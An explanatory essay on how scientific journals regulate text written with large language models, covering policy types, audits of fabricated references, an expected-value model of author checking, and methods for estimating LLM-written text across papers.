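# Should Journals Ban AI-Written Text or Hold Authors Responsible for It?

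## What do journals require of authors who write with language models?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most leading journals have added rules about large language models (LLMs), which are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text in answer to instructions. Researchers use LLMs to correct grammar, translate drafts, summarise earlier work and sometimes write whole passages. Most journals with a rule allow this if the human authors take responsibility for the result and declare the use. A few forbid LLM-written text. Both groups appeal to research integrity, meaning honest, accurate and accountable conduct and reporting of research, but they disagree about which rule protects it better.

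### How a paper reaches publication

One of the authors, called the corresponding author, submits the manuscript and handles the paperwork, such as the list of authors, the ethics committee's approval and the declarations of financial interests. An editor reads the manuscript and either rejects it at once or sends it to referees (also called peer reviewers), experts who usually do not work for the journal and who read the paper in confidence. The referees write reports, the authors revise the paper, and the editor decides whether to publish it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* that editors need not send a paper to referees or take the referees' advice, and may reject a paper even after accepting it if doubts about its integrity arise. After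 publication, readers can raise questions, and the journal can correct the paper or, in serious cases, retract it, which means formally withdrawing it.

Hardly anyone in this process repeats the research. Some editors ask an independent statistician to analyse trial data before they accept a study, and some require authors to share their data, but referees mostly work from the manuscript and its supplements. Publishers also run their own checks. PLOS, a non-profit publisher, checks for ethics approval and informed consent, and for copied text, duplicate submission and undeclared competing interests, according to its *Research integrity and publication ethics*. Editors still rely on the authors' word that they ran the experiment as they describe it and read the works they cite, because such checks cannot establish either.

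In medicine, the word "author" has a fairly exact meaning. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, and an author must meet all of them. An author must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data and their interpretation, drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it. This accountability includes ensuring that questions about the work's accuracy or integrity are properly investigated. An author should also be able to say which coauthor is responsible for which part, and should have confidence in their coauthors' contributions.

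ICMJE's drafting criterion can be met by drafting the paper or by reviewing it critically. A researcher who designed a trial but wrote none of the report can therefore be an author, as long as she read the draft critically, approved it and takes responsibility for it. A professional writer who wrote every sentence but did nothing else gets only an acknowledgement, because ICMJE lists writing assistance, language editing and proofreading among the contributions that don't qualify someone for authorship on their own. So even before ChatGPT, an author's name on a medical paper did not mean that this person had written the text. Readers of a philosophy article probably do assume this, because the argument and its wording are hard to separate in that field. Some of the disagreement over LLMs comes from these different assumptions between fields.

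### Editing, generating, and four kinds of rule

Most policies depend on a distinction between language editing and text generation. In language editing, an LLM corrects, polishes or translates text whose content the author supplied. In text generation, the LLM drafts passages, including some of their content. A chemist who writes a paragraph in Portuguese and has a model translate it into English is editing. If she gives the model a table of results and asks for a discussion section, she is generating text. Some uses are harder to classify. If she asks the model to make her paragraph clearer and it changes an "and" to "therefore", it has added a claim that she may not notice.

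Journals' rules fall into four kinds, which run from loose to strict.

The loosest policy lets authors use an LLM as they like without reporting it, but holds them responsible for the paper. Few journals adopt this outright. A journal on the Université Paris Cité platform comes close. *Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains that authors are entirely responsible for the integrity of their work whether or not they used AI. The journal's editors "will not attempt to detect if AI was used", and they ask for disclosure only where AI made a significant contribution.

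The standard policy holds authors responsible for everything in an article and requires them to state which AI tool they used and for what. Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, supplies a template declaration in its *Generative AI policies for journals*. In it, authors name the tool and their reason for using it, confirm that they reviewed and edited the output, and accept "full responsibility for the content of the published article". The Royal Society in London, in its *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*, asks authors to identify in the published statement which elements of the work AI generated. Its editors and referees then judge whether the use was appropriate, and the society may retract an article if it later discovers undeclared use.

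Some journals allow language models for certain tasks and forbid them for others. In its *AI policy*, the orthopaedics journal Acta Orthopaedica tells authors that LLM use in writing "should be limited to enhancing readability and language". Authors must not have a model do the literature review or draw scientific conclusions, and they must report in the methods section which program they used and how. In effect, the journal permits language editing but forbids most text generation.

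Some journals ban LLM-written text altogether, and the strictest also ban LLM editing and translation. *Science* banned generated text in January 2023 but switched to requiring disclosure later that year, and several journals introduced bans in 2026. In October, the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* made the case for a restrictive approach in its policy for contributors, referees and editors (BJPS 2026). The editors call their stance precautionary because philosophers have not agreed on the proper use of AI and the technology is changing quickly. In the meantime, they think it "less risky to err on the side of having an overly restrictive approach". They also give a reason specific to philosophy, which they regard as something people do for other people with understanding as its aim. On this view, a correct argument that no one had to understand to produce would miss part of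 the point. The editors expect to revise the policy as opinion settles. It applies only to new submissions, although they keep the right to act on older papers where the use of AI amounts to misconduct.

### How many journals have each rule

The best count comes from *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), which collected the policies of 5,114 journals in January 2025. All ranked in the top quarter of their fields by citations in the Journal Citation Reports. Of these, 3,556 journals, about 70 percent, required authors to disclose AI use, and 1,529 had no identifiable rule for authors' text. Only 27 prohibited AI use outright, and 2 allowed it without mandatory disclosure. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, mostly ones that previously had no rule, which would bring the share to roughly 85 percent. The numbers that prohibited AI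 use or allowed it without mandatory disclosure had barely changed.

He and Bu had one language model classify the policies, used a second as a check, and settled the disagreements by hand, so a policy that both models misread would have stayed misclassified. With groups of only 27 and 2, a handful of such errors would matter. The scheme also had no category for partial limits. A journal like *Acta Orthopaedica*, which permits LLM polishing and requires its disclosure but forbids LLM drafting, would presumably count as a disclosure journal. The 27 are therefore only the blanket bans, and the number of journals that forbid *some* LLM-written text must be much higher. The sample also leaves out journals below the top quarter and the bans of 2026.

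Only two of the 5,114 journals declared a policy of relying on authors' responsibility alone, but in practice this is much more common. Authors at the 1,529 journals without a rule were still responsible for their papers, and the journals' own instructions did not require them to mention an LLM. Many journals that do require disclosure exempt some uses, including the most ordinary one, language editing, and for these the author's responsibility is the only rule. The journal Polar Research, in *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools*, excuses authors from declaring LLM copyediting, including edits that make a text more concise. The academic publisher John Benjamins has a category of "GenAI use permitted without disclosure".

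The exemptions do not line up with one another:

| Body | Authors need not declare | Authors must declare |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | No exemption stated | Any AI-assisted technology used to produce the submission; writing assistance goes in the acknowledgements |
| Elsevier | Basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation; assistive technology for disabled authors | Substantive changes to sentence structure or organisation; translation |
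| Polar Research | Copyediting of human-written text, including shortening it | Other uses, at least in the acknowledgements |

An author who asks a model to tighten a paragraph thus has nothing to declare at *Polar Research*. At an Elsevier journal, she must declare the help if the model substantially reworked her sentences. At a journal that strictly follows ICMJE, she must always mention it. Since a rejected paper usually goes on to another journal, an unchanged manuscript can comply with one journal's rules and then break the next one's. These differences may help explain why 74 percent of the more than 2,600 researchers in a survey behind Oxford University Press's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) were unclear about what AI use they should disclose.

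### The revisions of 2026

Confusion of this sort is one reason so many publishers rewrote their policies in 2026. ICMJE started in January by adding a section on AI (ICMJE, 2026). In *Use of AI by Authors*, ICMJE asks journals to require authors to disclose their use of AI at submission, in both the cover letter and the paper. Authors should check AI output for errors, omissions and bias, and must be able to assert that the paper contains no plagiarism, including in text that a model produced. They may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Editors may treat nondisclosure as misconduct "in some circumstances".

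Elsevier's revision followed in August. *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026), the company's explanation, presents the changes mainly as clarification, with most of the new detail on images. The text rules are stricter than its friendly tone suggests. Authors may use a model to summarise literature, organise material and improve readability, but Elsevier lists as inappropriate the generation of sections "without genuine intellectual contribution from the author". If a model translates the paper, someone who knows both languages and the science should check the result. Elsevier also advises authors to keep a separate record of their AI use, such as prompts, outputs and tracked changes, which editors may ask to see. Without such a record, only the author can verify that the "genuine intellectual contribution" was made.

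The JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's group of journals, went further towards partial limits in the same month. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), a notice from a standards organisation for publishing and libraries, reports that the network explained why it prohibits certain uses and repeated that authors must answer for the accuracy of everything they submit, "whether AI generated or assisted or produced solely by humans". RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), from a rheumatology news site, lists the prohibitions. Authors must not use AI to generate references, and should not use it to generate opinion pieces, letters to the editor or online comments. References are where careless authors are most exposed to a model's inventions. Letters to the editor raise a different problem from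 fabrication, because their value depends on a particular clinician having held the opinion, and a model can quickly produce many plausible letters.

PLOS's rules were already demanding before it updated them in 2026. In May of that year, its *Ethical Publishing Practice* required authors to name each tool, describe how they used it and how they evaluated the validity of its output, and specify which parts of the article it affected. Authors also had to ensure that every statement of hypothesis, interpretation or conclusion represented their own ideas. PLOS treated any breach as misrepresentation, for which it could reject or retract the paper and notify the authors' institution. The update gathered the rules for authors, editors and referees in one place and clarified what authors must disclose. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge and the PLOS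 Medicine Staff Editors, 2026) introduced the changes to medical researchers on 2 December. Manusights, a commercial guide for authors, reports that PLOS does not require disclosure of language improvements such as spelling and grammar. If so, PLOS has joined the publishers that exempt light editing.

Other publishers changed their rules in the same months, though not all in the same direction. The American Physical Society loosened its rule, which had limited authors to polishing, condensing and light editing, with full disclosure. In June, according to the trade newsletter Knowledgespeak, it began allowing wider use if authors disclose details including how they verified the output. Springer Nature now grades uses of AI by risk (*Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*, 2026). It treats improving language or cleaning data as low risk, asks for more oversight and openness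 when AI suggests methods or helps interpret results, and does not let authors have AI generate their conclusions. None of these large publishers chose a general ban or relied on responsibility alone. They mostly hold authors responsible, require disclosure of substantial use, and forbid a few uses, which puts them closer to partial limits than their own descriptions suggest.

### Why an LLM cannot be an author

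Almost all journals agree that an AI tool cannot be an author. Some early papers listed ChatGPT as a co-author, and editors' organisations quickly ruled this out. ICMJE's reason is that authors must be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work, and a chatbot cannot be. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors on misconduct, said in a February 2023 position statement that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare whether it has a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. Elsevier adds that an author must be able to approve the final version and agree to its submission.

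These arguments would hold even for a model that wrote and reasoned without mistakes, because they concern accountability after publication. When a reader finds an impossible number in a table, the journal needs someone who can produce the data, explain the discrepancy and, if necessary, face the consequences. This is presumably why the position has lasted since early 2023 through several generations of models.

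Editors conclude that the human authors are responsible for the whole paper. COPE's statement, as reproduced by Oklahoma State University Library, holds them responsible "even \[for\] those parts produced by an AI tool" and liable for any breach of publication ethics. COPE's later retraction guidelines, issued in 2025, list undisclosed use of AI among the forms of misrepresentation for which journals should retract a paper, according to Library Learning Space (2025). A lead author who doubts a colleague's paragraph can ask him what he meant and hold him to the answer, but an author who doubts a paragraph drafted by a model has to check it against the data and the literature, because no one else ever held the view it expresses.

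### What a policy should secure

Four aims recur across these policies, and a rule can serve one well while doing nothing for another.

The most obvious requirement is accurate content, with real data, sound reasoning, and references that exist. Fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist, are the best-known inaccuracy in LLM text, and both Elsevier and *Polar Research* warn that authors may lose their paper over them. A doctor who acts on a false sentence is no better off if a human wrote it, so any rule should be judged by whether it reduces the number of false sentences that reach print. A ban on LLM text does this only indirectly, by removing one source of error, and holding authors responsible does it only if they check their papers.

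Honest attribution is a separate issue from accuracy, because readers, hiring committees and funders use a paper as evidence of what its authors did and understood. An entirely accurate paper can still mislead them about that. Disclosure requirements and prohibitions both address this problem directly, but both depend on authors telling the truth about something editors can seldom see.

A person must also answer for errors. That person has to know the work well enough to explain it and have something to lose if the explanation fails, so a name on the byline is not quite enough. Every journal discussed here insists on human responsibility in principle, but they differ in how much they do to enforce it. PLOS reserves the right to write to an author's employer, Elsevier's editors can ask for the prompts, and the Paris journal relies on its authors' good faith.

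The last aim is to keep the number of submissions within what referees can handle. Editors and referees have limited time to judge papers, and referees mostly do this work unpaid, between other duties. An LLM can cut the time needed to write a manuscript from weeks to hours, but the time needed to referee one carefully has not fallen in proportion, particularly where journals forbid referees to put manuscripts into outside AI tools. Disclosure does not reduce this workload. If an editor receives three hundred properly declared submissions and can find referees for only eighty, no one has broken the policy, but the editor must still reject most of the rest without review.

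## Does holding authors responsible make them check the text?

Editors and referees mostly take authors at their word, so an author-responsibility rule has to get authors to check the draft themselves. The reasoning is roughly that an author, who signs for the whole manuscript, knows what may happen if a reader finds a fabricated reference or a percentage that does not match the data. The journal may retract the paper, her university may investigate, and colleagues will be slower to trust her. This should lead her to open the cited works, compare the draft's numbers with her own tables, and cut whatever she cannot confirm before submitting. If this works, the journal rarely has to punish anyone.

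Whether an author checks the text depends largely on what she expects. She may think the draft is probably fine, that nobody would notice a mistake, or that a journal that noticed one would not act.

### When checking is worth an author's time

Suppose for the moment that the author cares only about her own time and career. Let *c* be the hours that checking takes, *q* the chance that the unchecked draft contains a fault, *d* the chance that someone finds the fault and the journal acts on it, and *S* the cost to the author if that happens, also in hours. If she does not check, she can expect to lose *q·d·S* on average. Assuming that a check would catch the fault, checking pays when

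*c* < *q·d·S*

Suppose, for illustration, that checking a draft takes 5 hours, an unchecked draft has a 30 percent chance of containing a fault, and an author who is caught loses 400 hours, or ten working weeks. These three figures are invented. The chance that a fault is caught, *d*, is set at 1.6 percent, based on an audit of biomedical papers which found that journals had corrected or retracted only that share of the papers with fabricated references. The expected loss from not checking is then 0.3 × 0.016 × 400, or about 1.9 hours, which is less than the 5 hours that checking takes. Checking saves the author time on average only if *d* exceeds about 4.2 percent.

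An author-responsibility rule changes little in this condition by itself. Authors already risked their reputations by making false statements before journals wrote AI policies, and a new sentence in the instructions does not make anyone look harder for faults. Heavier penalties, such as the preprint server arXiv's one-year ban, raise *S*, and automated reference checks raise *d*. With the example's other figures, heavier penalties alone would make checking worth an author's time only if *S* passed 1,000 hours, about half a working year.

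Some faults also take longer to check for than others. Searching for a title takes a minute or two, so an author can check that forty references exist in about an hour. Checking that each work supports the sentence that cites it means reading at least part of it, which could take ten hours or more for forty works. A purely self-interested author might therefore search for the titles and skip the reading. If responsibility makes authors check anything, it should make them check that their references exist.

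### The audit of 2.5 million papers

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, set out to count fabricated references after nearly publishing one, according to an interview with him in a Chinese newspaper (林, 2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*). He had used a chatbot to polish the language of a commentary. Knowing that such tools invent sources, he checked all the citations, as the rule expects of an author. The journal's editor still queried one, which turned out to be a nonexistent work that the chatbot had added.

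His team published its audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The audit covered papers that appeared between January 2023 and mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles run by the US National Library of Medicine. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the procedure. Many references include the number that the PubMed database assigns to each paper. The team's software looked up each of these numbers and compared the PubMed record with the details in the reference. After filtering out harmless mismatches, it searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four databases had it. If the work existed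 but had the wrong number attached, they recorded an ordinary reference error.

The team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. The rate had risen to one in 458 by 2025, and among papers from January to mid-February 2026 it was one in 277. Most of the affected papers had only one or two, which looks more like carelessness than wholesale invention, but 246 had three or more. In a 2025 article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check were fabricated, each fitted to the article's narrow topic and credited to real urologists. Review articles, which doctors and guideline committees often read in place of the original studies, had a fabrication rate 57 percent higher than other papers.

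When the team did its audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4 percent of the flagged papers. In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Topaz said that most people assume someone is checking, "but actual action remains very rare". The remaining 1.6 percent, about 45 papers, is only a rough guide to an author's chance of being caught. Many of the flagged papers were a few months old, and journals can take a year or more to retract, so the eventual share will be higher. If it tripled, it would just pass the 4.2 percent at which checking is worth an author's time in the example. But some of the 45 may have received only a correction to the reference list, which takes far less than ten weeks of an author's time.

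### What the audit leaves out

Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the 2,471,758 papers contained 125.6 million references. The team left out about 23 percent of these because they had no PubMed identifier. This omission probably matters more than its size suggests, because a work that does not exist has no identifier of its own. A reference to such a work entered the audit only if a person or program had attached another paper's identifier, so the team likely never checked many of the fabricated references.

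The team also estimated that 91 percent of the references its software flagged were fabricated, or roughly 3,700 of the 4,046. It did not estimate the software's recall, the share of all fabricated references that it flagged, so the number it missed is unknown.

The audit does not establish that LLMs caused the increase. The team inferred their role mainly from timing. LLMs became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, papers take 100 to 200 days to publish, and the steep rise began in mid-2024. But a paper drafted with ChatGPT in early 2023 should have appeared by that autumn, so the explanation works only if most authors took another year to start getting references from models. Paper mills, which sell manuscripts or authorship, may account for part of the rise. The team found two researchers who were the core coauthors of 11 papers in one surgical journal in a single year, with 15 fabricated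 references on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria. Someone who buys a paper is unlikely to check it, even if the journal holds authors responsible.

Finally, the audit team looked only for citations to works that do not exist, not for wrong numbers, faulty arguments or real studies cited for findings they do not contain.

### Other counts of fabricated references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, collected 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. They searched for each title in large scholarly databases, a method that does not need identifiers. Some titles always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the failures above the pre-LLM rate as fabricated. By August 2025 this excess was 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent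 on arXiv, and 1.91 percent on SSRN, a server for the social sciences and law. They estimate that there were nearly 147,000 fabricated references across the four collections in 2025.

They estimate that there were about 8,100 fabricated references in PubMed Central alone in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. The two teams did not sample exactly the same papers, but a gap this large supports the suspicion that most fabricated references have no PubMed identifier.

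Zhao and colleagues' method cannot identify which references are fabricated, and a change since 2022 in what the databases cover would also look like fabrication. But they have better evidence than timing that LLMs are involved. On arXiv, papers whose abstracts show more signs of LLM writing contain more unmatched references, and so do the subfields that appear to use LLMs most (a correlation of 0.44). They suggest that the rise came late because early chatbots mostly helped with prose, and tools that search for literature and assemble reference lists spread afterwards.

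Computer scientists, who publish mainly at conferences, have counted fabricated references in their own field's conference papers. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used software to flag 2,530 suspicious references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences, then checked each one by hand, which took 16 people about a month. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, covered three conferences on language processing, and *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) compares the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four computing venues.

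*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) shows how wrong such a count can be. Its first version reported that 17 percent of the references in a set of AI survey papers were phantoms. A recheck using the reference lists in the papers' source files put the rate at about 0.14 percent. The rest of the 17 percent came from software errors in extracting and classifying the references.

| Audit | Material | Fault counted | Result |
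|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.47 million biomedical papers, 2023 to early 2026 | Reference with a PubMed identifier that matches no known work | 1 paper in 2,828 (2023); 1 in 277 (early 2026) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers and preprints, 2020 to 2025 | Unmatched titles above the pre-LLM level | 0.21 to 1.91 percent of references, August 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 papers at AI and security conferences, 2020 to 2025 | Untraceable work, or seriously wrong title | 0.89 percent of papers (2020 to 2024); 1.61 percent (2025) |
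| Sakai and colleagues | All papers at three language-processing conferences, 2024 and 2025 | Work that does not exist | Nearly 300 papers, half of them at the latest conference |
| *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* | Four computing venues, 2021 and 2025 | Work missing from the journal or proceedings cited | Up to 6 percent of papers at some venues |
| *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* | 50 recent surveys of LLM research | Work that does not exist | About 0.14 percent of references |

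The levels differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because some rows count papers and others count references. But wherever researchers followed the same kind of publication over several years, they found an increase. Xu and colleagues' figures also show that authors were careless before LLMs. Between 2020 and 2024, nearly 1% of papers contained an invalid reference, and one wrong title appeared in 16 papers, probably because a website's "cite" button supplied it.

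### References that exist but do not support the claim

Citing a real work for a claim it does not support can mislead a reader as badly as citing an invented one, and it is far harder to spot. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 citations against their sources. They found that 16.9 percent of the citations had an error and 8.0 percent had a major one, which usually means that the source did not support the claim at all. One paper stated that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but the sources it cited never mentioned the disorder. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

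The individual studies vary widely, so the exact averages deserve little weight, but the trend is more informative. The citations date from 1984 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, and the error rate did not improve over that period. Human authors wrote the sentences and put their names to them, but that responsibility did not get them to reread their sources. Major errors of this kind were also about thirty times as common as Zhao and colleagues' estimate for fabricated references in PubMed Central, although one study counts citing sentences and the other counts entries in reference lists. A journal that perfectly enforced a ban on LLM text would still have these errors.

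LLMs could make citation problems worse or better, depending on how people use them. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), researchers simply asked models for biomedical references, and 55.4 percent of the answers were fabricated. For models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 percent. AI agents, which work through a research question in many steps, fabricate far fewer references. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of three agents on unsolved biomedical questions, nearly all the works they cited existed. But when two models, one of which was also among the agents tested, compared the claims with the titles and abstracts of the cited papers, one flagged 15.9 percent of the citations as pointing to the wrong paper, and the other flagged 10.6 percent.

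These rates are not strictly comparable with the 8.0 percent for human authors. The judges were models, and they read only abstracts, so they may have missed support in the body of a paper. An author who uses an agent has to look for a different kind of mistake. Searching for each title will catch nearly every paper an old chatbot invented but almost none of an agent's mistakes, because the papers an agent cites are all in the database.

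Journals cannot easily automate this kind of check. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts bad citations into nine categories. Some require only comparing words or numbers, such as 50 percent where the source has 30. Others require understanding the source, as when an author cites a study of Twitter for a claim about all social media, or cites a paper for a whole sentence when it supports only half. Liu and colleagues tested eight LLMs on 1,453 citations, most of which they or earlier researchers had deliberately distorted, and every model did worst on the categories that require understanding. For faults in those categories, *c* is high and *d* is close to zero, so a purely self-interested author has almost no reason to look for them.

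### What happened to authors who did not check

When a journal does act, an author can lose far more than ten working weeks. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese account of several retractions, describes a paper on fertility in Hong Kong that a Springer Nature journal retracted in December 2025, two months after publishing it, because AI had invented some of its references. The first author was a doctoral student, and the University of Hong Kong said it would deal with the student under its disciplinary procedures. The corresponding author, the student's professor, gave up an associate deanship over the references. The risk of such penalties gives senior researchers a reason to check their juniors' work, which is one of the better arguments for holding every author responsible.

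The same article reports that *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026. Its two authors had the PubMed numbers of the papers they wanted to cite. They asked Microsoft Copilot to turn the numbers into formatted references and did not look at the result. Most of the dozen or so works in the published list could not be found in public databases. The commentary also contained an AI-generated figure, which broke a separate rule. Checking the references would have taken perhaps twenty minutes, so even a small risk of a *PNAS* retraction should have been enough to make the authors do it. The most likely explanation is that they regarded formatting as clerical work in which nothing could go wrong. An author decides whether to check based on her own estimate of *q*, so no penalty will make her check if she thinks *q* is zero.

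Some people also have less to lose than a professor does. In May 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by a US high-school student who had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not verified them before submitting. A retraction cannot cost a school pupil a deanship, a grant or a permanent post. Editors do not have that excuse, yet in November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial on academic freedom by the editors of its own *Journal of Further and Higher Education*. The editors could not explain how fake references had got into it, according to *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) on Retraction Watch, a news site that follows retractions. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's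 *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

Discovery does not always lead to action, and *d* requires both. In November 2025 a pharmaceutical journal owned by Springer Nature published a paper that cited a nonexistent *Nature* article by one of Retraction Watch's founders. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the journal still had not updated the paper a year later, even though few researchers are better placed than this founder to get a fake reference corrected.

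An editor or referee may also catch a fault before publication, as Topaz's editor did. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 preprints with unmatched references from the biology server bioRxiv into their published versions, and 85.3 percent of the fabricated references were still there. At most 15 percent had disappeared, some presumably because the authors rechecked them. The penalty at this stage is usually light, an awkward email or at worst a rejection. If it takes 20 hours of the author's time, a 15 percent chance of a fault being caught adds 0.9 hours to the expected loss in the example. That brings the total to 2.8 hours, well short of the five hours that checking takes.

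### Authors who would check anyway

Defenders of author responsibility can point out that Topaz's team found no fabricated reference in 99.9 percent of the papers, and that even in early 2026 the figure was 99.6 percent. This is a serious argument, and it has some force even after allowing for the references that the audit left out. If one biomedical paper in ten contained a single unchecked reference from a chatbot as unreliable as the 2026 models in the test, around 3.5 percent of papers would have a fabricated one. The audit found about a tenth of that in early 2026. So authors must be checking, or using tools that look up real papers, or not getting references from models at all, any of which is good news for the journals that trust them.

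The 99.6 percent includes authors who compiled their reference lists by hand, so it is weak evidence of how authors who rely on models behave. If only one paper in ten took references from an LLM, the one in 277 would become about one in 28 among those papers. The audit also tests only the easiest check, and passing it does not show that authors compared the model's summary of a study with the study itself.

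In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 91.5 percent said that authors bear the primary responsibility for accurate citations, and about 87 percent said that they verify references. Yet 41.5 percent admitted to pasting in bibliographic entries without checking them, and 13 of the 75 who used AI tools had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who had worked as reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly. The sample is small, and people tend to overstate their own diligence. The unchecked entries are less alarming than they sound, since most respondents get them from Google Scholar, which is usually right. Still, the survey suggests that researchers who accept responsibility for their citations don't always check them.

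The condition *c* < *q·d·S* leaves out conscience. Most researchers do not want to publish something false, whether or not anyone finds out, and this gives them a reason to check that does not depend on *d*. Let *H* be the number of hours that an author would give up to avoid putting a fault into print. Checking then pays when

*c* < *q* × (*d·S* + *H*)

In the example, checking is worthwhile if *H* is at least about ten hours. That is little to someone who has spent a year on a study, which probably explains why so many authors check even though journals so rarely punish those who don't. For these authors, a responsibility rule serves less as a threat than as a reminder that the model's sentences are now theirs.

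Topaz thinks many of the papers his team flagged contain honest mistakes. Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The increase in unmatched references came mostly from papers in which they were a small fraction of the list, and papers in which they made up half or more hardly became more common. Authors who cited unmatched works tended to be inexperienced. On average they had published 27 percent less than comparable authors in PubMed Central and 73 percent less on SSRN, though their output has grown faster than their peers' since 2023. Papers with one author or a small team had higher rates of unmatched references than those with large teams. A newcomer has to look up works that an expert would recognise, so her *c* is higher, and a lone author has no colleague to notice what she missed.

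Better models may also weaken the habit of checking among conscientious authors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that the more people trust AI, the less likely they are to catch its mistakes. The condition gives the same result without assuming laziness, because *q* multiplies everything on the right-hand side, including conscience. If an author's *H* is 20 hours and the example's other figures stay the same, the right-hand side is 7.9 hours at a *q* of 0.3, so she spends the five hours checking and, if her check is thorough, publishes no faults. If a better model cuts *q* to 0.15, the right-hand side falls to 4.0 hours and she stops checking. Her published work becomes less accurate even though the model's error rate has halved, because 15 percent of her papers now contain a fault. An author who never checked would benefit from the same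 improvement, so the overall effect depends on how many authors check now, which a survey of 94 people cannot settle.

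## Can a journal tell which text a language model wrote?

To enforce a ban, an editor has to find LLM-written text in manuscripts whose authors say there is none. Disclosure requirements raise the same problem, because a paper whose author used a model without disclosing it looks like any other. Researchers can estimate fairly well how much of the text in thousands of papers a model wrote or edited, but an editor has to judge a single manuscript, which is much harder.

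### Counting LLM text across many papers

Language models use certain words unusually often. After 2022, words such as "crucial", "pivotal" and "additionally" spread through research papers much faster than before. An excess-vocabulary count estimates how many papers would have contained such words without language models and subtracts that estimate from the actual number.

Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, used Dimensions, a database that searches the full text of millions of articles, to count the articles in each year that contained at least two of eight marker words. Up to 2022, the share of such articles never grew by more than 11.5 percent in a year. If it had kept growing at that maximum rate, 848,699 articles in 2024 would have contained two of the words. The actual number was 1,580,170, a surplus of about 731,000, or 12.2 percent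 of all articles published that year.

As a check, Gray ran the same calculation on "red", "blue" and "yellow", which LLMs aren't expected to overuse. The surplus was 0.6 percent for articles with any one of these words, and there was none for articles with two, so a change in what the database covers can't explain the result. But the 12.2 percent figure depends on the choice of marker words, and his other lists gave figures between 2.4 and 11.6 percent. Lists of rare words give low figures partly because many LLM-assisted papers don't contain them. Human authors who pick up "pivotal" from their reading raise the figures.

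A mixture estimate treats a body of papers as a blend of human and LLM sentences and finds the proportion that best fits the frequencies of all the words in them. Researchers measure how often each word appears in papers from before ChatGPT, then have a model write or rewrite similar papers and measure the same frequencies there. As an invented example, suppose "crucial" appears in 2 percent of human sentences and 12 percent of LLM sentences. If it appears in 4 percent of the sentences in new papers, the LLM share is (4 − 2) / (12 − 2), or 20 percent.

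With thousands of words, no single share fits every word exactly, so the researchers choose the one that makes the observed text most probable. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of sentence *x* in human writing and *Q*(*x*) its probability in LLM writing, they look for the share *α* that maximises

Σ log[(1 − *α*)·*P*(*x*) + *α*·*Q*(*x*)]

over all the sentences. He and Bu used a maximum-likelihood estimate of this type for the abstracts of 5.2 million papers. They warn that it holds for groups of papers and not for single manuscripts, and that it can't separate polishing from drafting. An *α* of 20 percent could mean that a fifth of the papers came entirely from a model, or that every author had a model rewrite a fifth of the sentences.

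Both methods also become less reliable as LLM vocabulary changes. It changes partly because authors avoid words associated with LLMs. "Delve" became less common once people recognised it as a sign of ChatGPT. Dmitry Kobak, a data scientist at the University of Tübingen, used an excess-vocabulary count to find LLM help in about one in seven biomedical abstracts from 2024. He thinks the true rate could be higher because authors avoid such words, according to *New Study* (2025). New models also favour different words, so a mixture estimate that takes its *Q* from a 2023 model will probably undercount text from a 2026 model.

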